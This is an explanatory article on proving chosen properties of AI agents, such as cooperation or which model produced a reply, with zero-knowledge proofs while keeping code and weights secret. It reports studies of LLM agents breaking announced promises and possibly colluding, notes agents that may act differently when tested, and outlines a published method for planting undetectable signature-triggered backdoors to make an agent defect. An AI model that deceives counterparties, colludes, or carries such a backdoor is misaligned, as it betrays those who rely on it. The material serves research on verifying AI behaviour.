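# Proving chosen properties of an AI agent without revealing its code or weights

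## Why an agent would prove one property and keep the rest secret

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Agents buy, negotiate and share resources with other agents, and many of these dealings go better for both sides if each can tell in advance how the other will act. One way is to read the other agent's code or, if it runs on a neural network, its weights, the numbers set by training. Few principals will allow that, since these files can contain their prices, methods and weak points. Cryptography and specialised hardware let an agent prove one chosen fact about itself, such as that it cooperates with others that cooperate, while keeping the rest hidden.

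### What a promise is worth

The usual model of the difficulty is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players, here agents A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are these, with A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the four numbers: 5 is the temptation T to defect against a cooperator, 3 the reward R for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment P for mutual defection, and 0 the sucker's payoff S. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and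 get 1 when they could each have had 3.

Suppose B first sends the message "I will cooperate." Economists call this cheap talk, because sending it doesn't reduce B's payoff and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two tests for such a message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend who wants company at dinner, passes both tests. B's promise fails both. It isn't self-signalling, because B gains from A's cooperation whatever B plans to do: B's payoff rises from 1 to 5 if B defects, and from 0 to 3 if B cooperates. It isn't self-committing, because if A believed the promise and cooperated, B would earn 5 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. Believing the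 promise wouldn't give A a reason to cooperate either, since A earns more by defecting even when B is certain to cooperate. Knowing that B's cooperation depends on A's own could give A that reason.

That argument is about payoffs, and real players do not always follow them. Farrell and Rabin themselves point to studies in which people, at moderate stakes, want to cooperate if the other player does. Language models, which drive many current agents, vary in how reliably they keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine frontier models a publicly announced action in six one-shot games, and the models departed from it in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had written the announcements, though, so this is a weak test of the models' honesty. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let groups of five agents make their own promises over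 ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the rest. Llama-4-Maverick broke its word 98.6% of the time in one game. Some of this did no harm. In another game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. But where promise-breaking was most common, the agents' private plans nearly always included it beforehand.

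However, some evidence suggests that AI agents can be trustworthy. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, in groups that all ran the same model, with no communication and nobody in charge. Claude cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-4o 99.7%, while Qwen never did. When the agents could talk, Qwen had the worst record of keeping promises, but it still broke only 13.3% of its explicit ones. An AI agent's promises are therefore sometimes reliable, but a stranger who has to decide whether to trust the agent cannot tell when.

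### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose. Each principal hands in a program instead of an action, and each program may read the other's text before it picks the action. This takes no exotic technology: a program is a list of instructions and also a file, which another program can open and compare. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma comes down to one line:

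> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.

If both principals submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each side earns 3. If B's principal submits any other program, the texts differ, so A's program defects and B earns at most 1 (0 if the new program cooperates). The same applies to A's principal, so neither has a reason to switch.

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could raise its agent's payoff by changing only its own program. Formally, if U_A(p, q) is A's payoff when A's principal submits p and B's submits q, then U_A(p, q) ≥ U_A(p′, q) for every program p′ that A's principal could have submitted, and the same holds for B. The copy-matching trick is older than this term, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee from 1984 and Howard from 1988. The trick succeeds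 where the promise fails because A's action depends on which program B's principal submits, and B's principal cannot take that program back once both are running. Game theorists would call the submitted program a strategic commitment, which is a restriction on one's own future actions that others can rely on.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Matching text is also a crude test, because adding a blank line to one copy makes two programs with the same logic defect against each other.

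Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that test how another program behaves rather than how its code is written. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches every possible proof up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. So long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the search is long enough, even though each one's decision depends on what it can prove about the other's.

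DUPOC receives the other program in full but acts on a single fact about it. If one fact is enough for the decision, the other side could prove that fact and keep the rest secret. This fits a model by Duclaux and colleagues, in which a program receives a belief about the other side's code instead of the code itself. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the other principal might have submitted. Full disclosure puts all the probability on one program. With no disclosure, the belief is the same whatever the other side submits. A proof of one property lies in between, because it rules out every program that lacks the property but doesn't reveal which of the remaining programs was submitted.

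In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where programs that earned more became more common. The researchers treat this partly as a warning, because agents whose job is to check one another might collude instead. Cooperation between two agents can therefore harm the people who rely on them.

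### What full disclosure gives away

Refusing all threats is sensible for an agent in the long run, because extortionists have little reason to threaten someone who never pays. Most principals would still want an exception for a threat too large to bear, so the code might tell the agent to give in if the threatened loss exceeds £50,000. An extortionist who has read the code can threaten a loss of £50,001 and collect. One who hasn't must guess the threshold, and large threats usually take more resources to mount than small ones. The agent does best if everyone believes it will never give in, so it has a motive to misstate its threshold and nobody should take its word for it.

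Less obvious settings can be just as sensitive. If an agent stops deliberating after a fixed number of steps, an opponent who knows that number can create a situation just complicated enough to make it go wrong. A buying agent's instructions may include the highest price its principal will pay, and a seller who reads them will ask for that price. Game theorists call such private information the player's type. Code and weights are also valuable. A rival with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and a company that shows its methods to every counterparty soon loses its trade secrets.

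Sometimes an agent can't prove one fact without revealing another that it wants to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer that a strong country 2 will reject, leading to a war that harms both. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would then be certain to gain from a sneak attack, whereas an attack made without that knowledge has an even chance of a gain and an even chance of a larger loss. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war even though it could have proved its strength.

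Security engineers have long objected to relying on secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces the objection to the late nineteenth century and to what is now Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay safe even if the enemy steals its design. *Increased security through open source* (2008) similarly argues that publishing code makes software safer in the long run, even though it helps attackers, who need only one hole while the defender must close them all.

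Outside review probably helps remove bugs from an agent's code, but it won't remove a threat threshold or a price ceiling, because these aren't bugs. They are more like the key in a cipher, the one part that Kerckhoffs's principle allows to stay secret.

### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised the idea in 1985, according to IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof*. Wikipedia's article on zero-knowledge proofs gives an example with playing cards. The prover draws a card from an ordinary pack of 52, looks at it and lays it face down. To prove that it is red, she shows the verifier all 26 black cards from the remaining 51. The hidden card must be red, but the verifier does not learn which red card it is.

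Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If the hidden card is red, the prover can lay out all 26 black cards. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability. In the card example that probability is zero, because if the hidden card is black, the prover can find only 25 others. In many cryptographic proofs it is tiny but not zero. If a cheating prover has a one-in-two chance of surviving each round of questioning, the chance of surviving twenty independent rounds is about one in a million. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The prover would lay out the same black cards whether the hidden card was the ace of hearts or the two of diamonds. All of this assumes an ordinary pack, since a prover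 who had added an extra black card could cheat. Cryptographic proofs also rest on assumptions.

Putting the card face down on the table also stops the prover from swapping it later. The digital equivalent is a cryptographic commitment, a short published value that fixes hidden data. Usually it is a hash, a fingerprint of the data that in practice no other data will match. The prover has to mix in a random value, or others may be able to work out the secret from the hash. If the secret is a whole-pound price between £1 and £1,000, for example, anyone can hash all thousand candidates and see which one matches. NIST, the US standards agency, describes many zero-knowledge proofs in terms of a public "instance" and a secret "witness" consistent with it. For an agent, the instance could be a cryptographic commitment to its code, and the witness the code itself. The prover would then prove that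 the committed code has a certain property. Unlike a strategic commitment, a cryptographic commitment fixes only data and does not bind anyone to an action.

Two related tools are secure multiparty computation (MPC) and trusted execution environments (TEEs). MPC is a protocol that lets parties compute an agreed function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. A 2017 proposal for checking an agent's encrypted code has the same aim. A TEE is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs in it.

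### Three questions for the verifier

Suppose an agent offers a proof that its code cooperates with cooperators. A careful verifier has three questions.

You can tell whether the copy-matching program has the property by reading its one line of code. For a million lines of software, or for weights that nobody can read as instructions, it may be hard to state the property exactly, let alone prove it.

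A proof about a file applies only to that file, and the agent may be running different code. *Increased security through open source* raises this problem for published software, where nothing directly guarantees that the running program matches the source that reviewers read. A cryptographic commitment does not solve this by itself, because a principal can publish the hash of one program and run another.

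A proof about an agent's code does not show that the code controls the agent's action. Tennenholtz assumes that the players' chosen actions take effect, but notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether players whose intentions are visible to all would carry them out when they would do better to ignore them. An agent may run exactly the code it described, and that code may output "cooperate", while an employee of the principal, or a second program with the same password, sends the order to defect. In the game above, that earns the principal 5 instead of 3.

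## Zero-knowledge proofs that a reply came from a fixed, hidden model

Most current agents run on a language model, so verifiers are usually concerned with its weights. Agent B's principal can publish a cryptographic commitment to one set of weights and run another. A proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) rules this out for a single reply by showing that the committed weights produce it from a given prompt. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the statement as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x the prompt, y the reply, F the network's calculation and r a random seed. The seed is needed because language models usually pick their words partly by chance. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier sees x and y but learns nothing else about W.

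Researchers developed these proofs mostly for customers of hosted models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money, a change customers can't reliably detect from answer quality. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have a similar problem, because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. The same proofs would let an agent show a stranger which model is answering.

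### From weights to whole numbers

The prover starts by committing to the weights. It cuts the file into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing any weight changes the root. The prover can later reveal a single block, along with the few hashes that connect it to the root, without revealing the others. Current systems expand the data with an error-correcting code before hashing it. Two different sets of weights then give encodings that differ in a large share of places, so revealing a few random blocks is enough to tell them apart.

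The next step is to turn the network into a calculation with exactly one right answer. Neural networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it is handling, so the same prompt can give slightly different numbers on different runs. Occasionally this changes a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step, and then every later token may change too.

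Provers therefore replace the network with an integer version. In Solberg's version, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, and each column of weights has a power-of-two scale that gives the actual size of its numbers. The definition fixes every rounding step, so two computers that follow it always get the same result.

The proof handles these integers modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by it. This makes the arithmetic fast, but it could also let a dishonest prover pass off a false result. Modulo 7, for example, 15 and 8 are the same, so a prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 8. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433. The largest sums in the network's linear layers have 32,768 terms of at most 127 × 127 each, or about 529 million, so they are too small to wrap around. The other steps need similar bounds, and Solberg supplies one for each.

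### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Take two small ones, where A holds the numbers that reach a layer and B holds the layer's weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier could multiply A by B again, but that is the work it wants to avoid. It can pick a random vector r instead, say (1, 2), and check whether A(Br) equals Cr:

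- Br = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the results would differ. But a prover who knew r in advance could change the second row of C to (45, 49) and still pass, since 45 + 2×49 is also 143. So the verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. If the verifier draws each entry of r at random from the numbers below a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which for Solberg's prime is about one in two billion. The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of one model in Solberg's tests, takes 134 billion multiplications, while checking the product takes 79 million.

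This check hides nothing, because the verifier needs all of A, B and C, and B contains the weights. With sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, the verifier needs much less data. It combines the rows of C as well as the columns, which r combined in the check above, reducing C to a single number.

Say the verifier picks 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns. Blending two rows with a number u means multiplying the first by 1 − u and the second by u, then adding the results. Columns work the same way. The rows of A blend into −1×(1, 2) + 2×(3, 4) = (5, 6), and the columns of B blend into −2×(5, 7) + 3×(6, 8) = (8, 10). Blending the rows of C with 2 and its columns with 3 gives 100. If C is the product of A and B, then 100 must equal 5×8 + 6×10, and it does.

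The prover can show this without handing over the lists (5, 6) and (8, 10):

1. It takes the line 5 + t, which equals 5 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, and the line 8 + 2t, which equals 8 and 10 at the same points. It multiplies them to get g(t) = 40 + 18t + 2t², and sends the three coefficients.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 4, and works out that g(4) = 144.
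4. The prover opens one value for A and one for B at t = 4, with evidence that they fit its cryptographic commitments. They are 9 and 16, and 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover had put 51 into C. The blend of C would then be 106, and the prover would have to send a quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, which can't be the true g. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so checking at a random t would almost certainly reveal the mismatch. For longer lists the prover repeats the procedure, halving the lists each time, so 5,120 entries take 13 rounds. The verifier's starting number, 100 in this example, can come from the check on a later layer. Solberg's prover works backwards through the network in this way, from the reply to the prompt.

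### Lookup tables, hashes and verification

Between the matrix products, a network applies nonlinear functions such as the exponential, which it uses to turn scores into proportions. These functions are hard to express with additions and multiplications, so the prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs. A crude table for 8e⁻ˣ would have four rows: 0 gives 8, 1 gives 3, 2 gives 1, and 3 gives 0. The prover must then show that every pair it used appears in the table.

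One method, LogUp, does this with fractions. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and codes each pair as input + 10 × output, so the rows of the table become 80, 31, 12 and 3. If the network looked up 1 twice and 2 once, its codes are 31, 31 and 12. The prover states how often it used each row, the verifier picks another random number, say 100, and these two sums must match:

1/(100 − 31) + 1/(100 − 31) + 1/(100 − 12) = 2/(100 − 31) + 1/(100 − 12)

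The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each row of the table, multiplied by that row's count. If the prover had once written 4 as the output for 1, the code for that lookup would be 41, and the left side would contain 1/59. No row produces that fraction, so the sums would differ unless the prover was extremely lucky.

Solberg's table has 67 million rows, and a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups. Adding the same fraction p times gives zero modulo a prime p, so with this many lookups a prover could hide a false value by repeating it p times. To prevent this, Solberg splits the lookups into chunks of about a billion each, which is fewer than p.

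In the proofs described so far, the verifier supplies random numbers while the proof is under way. The Fiat–Shamir transform lets the prover take them from a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. The prover can't tailor its earlier messages to the numbers, because changing a message changes the hash and therefore the numbers. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover. A cheating prover can still try many versions in private until one passes, so designers make the chance of success per try tiny. Solberg puts it at 2⁻¹⁰³, which includes the effect of a puzzle that the prover must solve for each try. With 2⁶⁰ tries, the chance of cheating successfully would still be only about one in nine trillion. These figures assume a correct implementation, and researchers have found flaws in deployed proof systems that let provers get false statements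 accepted, sometimes because the hash left out part of the statement.

The verifier needs the Merkle root, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The verifier's program recomputes the challenges and checks every round and every opening. It must get the root from a source other than the server it is checking, such as a public registry, because a dishonest server could supply the root for a different model.

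Solberg adds that the verifier must see the model's full input. If the server has secretly added its own instructions before the prompt, the verifier rejects the proof because it covers a different text from the one the verifier has. An agent's hidden instructions may well contain its principal's price ceiling, so a proof that requires showing them could protect the weights, which often belong to another company, but expose the principal's negotiating position. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes including the hidden instructions in the cryptographic commitment to the weights. The verifier would then know that the instructions had stayed the same, but not what they were.

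### Hiding the weights

Sumcheck isn't zero-knowledge, although it shows the verifier far less than the whole matrix. The coefficients the prover sends and the values it opens all depend on the weights, and anyone who collects enough of them can solve for the weights. Solberg calculates that a client of Sable, the system in the paper, could recover a full column of weights after about 19,000 proofs. Each proof opens every column at 153 random places and reveals four encoded numbers at each. A full column holds about 8.4 million weights, encoded as twice as many numbers, and any half of those numbers determine the column. Serving a secret model through Sable would in effect publish it, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

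Hiding requires two additions. First, the prover mixes random values into the encoded weights before hashing them, so that the few numbers it later reveals look random. Second, it masks its sumcheck messages. Before each sumcheck, it commits to a random polynomial, the mask, and states the sum of its values at 0 and 1. If the mask is 7 + 5t + 3t², those values are 7 and 15, so the sum is 22. The verifier replies with a random multiplier, such as 3, and the prover runs the protocol on g plus three times the mask. It now sends the coefficients 61, 33 and 11 instead of g's own 40, 18 and 2. The verifier can still check that the new polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 61 and 105, add up to 100 + 3×22 = 166, but it can't recover g without knowing the mask.

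FlashProve, Anthropic's system, hides the weights, but the supply of randomness in the encoded weights can run out. Solberg notes that one cryptographic commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider then needs a new commitment, which is a small burden because preparing one takes about 39 minutes.

### How fast provers have become

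*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) says that a cryptographic proof typically takes at least a thousand times the computing resources of the computation itself. In 2024, zkLLM produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights), taking about 15 minutes per proof. Sources dispute how much of the models' computation it covered, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) says that it covered only particular components, such as the step that turns scores into proportions.

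DeepProve, a system by Gailly and colleagues, covers every token of a reply. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's more recent Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. When they spread the proving over several machines, the rate rose to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Although a model writes one token at a time, newer systems don't need a separate proof for each token, because each depends only on the ones before it. Once the reply is complete, the prover can feed the whole text through the network in one pass and check at every position that the model would have chosen the token that follows. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent's entire record of work, including results from outside tools. Without proofs for those results, a dishonest provider could run the right model but feed it a made-up web page.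 On GPT-2, with a record of 512 tokens, the prover needed 0.40 seconds per token.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare, works at a much larger scale. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. On one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had produced a proof for this model, and that system took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

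Part of the gain comes from working only on the parameters each token uses. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that another part comes from handling requests in batches after the replies are finished. The prover needs only one GPU because it loads the weights from ordinary memory one layer at a time. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

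The headline speed applies to batches of 24 requests, each of which takes nearly four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens a second. *Maverick*, a paper on a competing method that shares the test model's name, gives the wait as 58.8 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt. That is fast enough for two agents settling a contract but too slow for agents that trade many times a second.

The other drawback is the amount of computing required. Pogorelec reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times when the ordinary service is at its busiest and most efficient. If a reply costs a tenth of a penny in GPU time, its proof costs between 7 and 10 pence. A principal might pay to prove only the message that closes a deal. Trusted hardware is far cheaper, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker.

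Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the fast verifier intended for use agreed with it on every test proof. This is stronger assurance than most cryptographic software has. However, as Pogorelec notes, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

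### What each proof covers

FlashProve's speed in tokens is easy to misread because, by default, a proof covers the whole text as input but checks only one token of output, the one that the model rates most likely to come next. Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a finished reply, but against a looser standard than the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice between likely tokens or detect when someone has cut a reply short. The text can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages.

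If an agent has to answer "cooperate" or "defect", the other side may need a proof of only one token. The missing check on randomness is more serious. Suppose B's model outputs "cooperate" one time in ten. If nothing fixes the random seed, B's principal can run the model until it outputs "cooperate" and then prove that reply. Sable mostly prevents this by deriving the seed partly from a number that the verifier chooses. B's principal could still refuse to answer until the verifier chose a number that gave the reply it wanted, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

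Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices and the stopping rule, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 US cents. This was about 50 times as long as generating the same tokens with Solberg's own integer version, and about 90 times as long as with standard serving software. The proofs also leak the weights and are large, at about 135 MiB for that text.

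Both systems' proofs cover an integer version of the model, which doesn't always agree with the original. FlashProve's version ranked a different token first than the 16-bit model did at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. These differences seem to do little harm overall. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But an agent's decision may depend on a single token, so an evaluator who wants to vouch for the committed model should test the integer version.

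A provider can deal with the mismatch in two ways. It can serve the integer version to everybody, as Solberg intends, and accept the small loss of quality. Or it can keep serving the original and prove the reply with the integer version, but then the two will sometimes disagree and even an honest provider won't be able to produce a proof. Song objects that this also leaks information. Whether a proof exists depends on the hidden calculation, so someone who sends enough prompts can learn about the model from the pattern of missing proofs.

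FlashProve-Next checks the floating-point calculation that the provider ran. Its designer, Song, is an independent researcher, though the name suggests a successor to Anthropic's system. The provider records the intermediate results of each reply and commits to them. A hash then selects blocks of the calculation at random, and the provider proves that each selected block is correct to within the rounding error that the hardware could have caused. Because every block starts from recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

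Random checks can't guarantee that every block is right. At Song's default setting, the proof only shows that less than half of the calculation, measured by the work involved, is wrong. If exactly half were wrong, each random check would miss the errors half the time, and 105 checks would all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a prover who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. The system checks three separate pools this way, so it needs 315 samples. Lowering the tolerated share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

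This is a reasonable tradeoff for a customer who suspects that a company is saving money with a cheaper model, since a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. It is a poor tradeoff for an agent's counterparty, because a principal could run the committed model honestly and then change one crucial word in the reply. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output outside the guarantee, and the default setting also allows just under half of the tokens in a reply to break the rules.

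The design is also unfinished. The argument that its newest prover reveals nothing still has a gap, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. A more limited check on a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds, but it revealed the weights it used.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation checked | Integer version, every step | Integer version, every step | Original, random samples |
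| Output checked | One token by default | Whole reply | Random samples of tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, argument incomplete |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB for a 0.6-billion-parameter model |

Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time to milliseconds by accepting an even weaker guarantee. Their prover commits to the output of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer, checks its value against the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The verifier sees some of the model's internal values, so the method isn't zero-knowledge. Its main guarantee applies to a server that has swapped in a model that behaves substantially differently. B's principal might instead retrain the committed model slightly, so that it defects in one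 rare situation and otherwise acts as before. Anchuri and colleagues' tests used very different models, so we can infer little from them about whether checking a few random paths would catch such a change.

### The model behind one reply

Suppose B uses FlashProve's setting for whole replies to show that Llama 4 Maverick wrote "I will cooperate." A now knows which model made the promise, but would be foolish to rely on the promise, because agents running on that model broke their word almost every time in one of Shi and colleagues' games. If the model is secret, A knows only that the reply came from the weights that the root of a Merkle tree commits to.

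The root becomes more useful if A can connect it to other evidence. If an evaluator A trusts has published test results for weights with the same root, A could use the proof to confirm that those results apply to the model it is dealing with. A could also send B a hundred test prompts and ask for a proof of each reply. B's model might answer them all well and still defect on the next prompt, perhaps because it can distinguish tests from real use. To rule that out, A would need a proof about how the weights behave on prompts not yet sent.

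## Zero-knowledge proofs about how hidden code or weights behave

Write D(m) for the decision that B's agent makes on receiving the message m, and V(m) = 1 if m contains a valid proof from the other side. A wants B to prove this:

∀m: V(m) = 1 ⇒ D(m) = cooperate

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so B's agent cooperates whenever a message contains a valid proof. B's principal doesn't want to be exploited, so it would add a second line, V(m) = 0 ⇒ D(m) = defect. Together, the two lines define conditional cooperation.

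One bad message makes the formula false, and nobody can test every message, because a 608-byte message can take 2⁴⁸⁶⁴ forms. Random tests can support the weaker claim that an agent rarely misbehaves. If an agent misbehaves on 1% of messages, 300 random tests will all miss the problem only about 5% of the time, so an agent that passes them all probably misbehaves on less than 1% of them. But real messages aren't random, and B's principal may know which one makes its agent defect.

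Researchers have designed zero-knowledge proofs for four kinds of statements about a hidden program or model. In the table, f(W, x) is the output of a model with weights W on input x.

| What the prover shows | The statement |
|---|---|
| A test score | The weights W answer at least a share s of n given questions correctly |
| A certificate for a region | ∀x within a distance ε of x₀: f(W, x) = f(W, x₀) |
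| A fact about a program | Every possible run of the program P meets the specification φ |
| A training history | Training procedure T, applied to starting weights W₀ and data S, produces W |

### Test scores

A proof of inference covers one reply, so a test score can be proved with a set of these proofs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, prove the model's reply to each question and include the same hash of the weights in every proof. Anyone can then check the proofs, mark the answers and work out the score. But if all the answers are published, a rival could train a copy of the model on them, and a critic could calculate scores that the principal never meant to reveal, such as a face-recognition system's accuracy by race. A further proof can avoid this by taking the individual proofs as secret input and outputting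 only the total.

In 2024, these proofs were impractical for language models. Proving a single inference of a model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, so proving one-token answers to a thousand questions would have taken 32 days. At FlashProve's speed, proving the same number of answers from a model more than a million times larger could take less than three hours.

A principal can also cheat on a published test by training its model on the answers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor choose how to score the model, then having the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system proves a score on those texts and nothing about the training run. The score can measure how well the model predicts the next token, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests.

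Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

If A drew 300 scenarios at random after B had committed to its weights, a perfect score would be good evidence that B's agent rarely defects in similar scenarios. This may be enough for small everyday deals, but it is poor protection against a principal that plans a single large betrayal.

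### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to add one to any model so that no feasible amount of testing will find it. Their method uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

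1. The attacker creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one.
2. The attacker adds a step to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on another part.
3. If it is, the model gives the output that the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives its normal output.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The result therefore assumes only that forging signatures is infeasible, an assumption that much of the internet's security also relies on.

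B's principal could do this to an otherwise cooperative agent. When a betrayal would benefit the principal, it could insert a signed string into the agent's input, perhaps through a price feed it controls. A would find nothing with 300 tests, or even with 300 million.

Someone who could read the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues' second result hides a backdoor even from such readers, but only for certain simple learning algorithms, which apply fixed random transformations to the input and train a model on the results. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. No one has extended this result to the large language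 models behind current agents.

Two later papers narrow the threat, though neither helps A much. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025) that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, which is unlikely for decisions about whom to trust. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates these constructions from backdoors that an attacker plants by adding bad examples to the training data. That distinction matters to a company that trains on strangers' data, but B's principal can write the weights itself and so doesn't need to poison the data.

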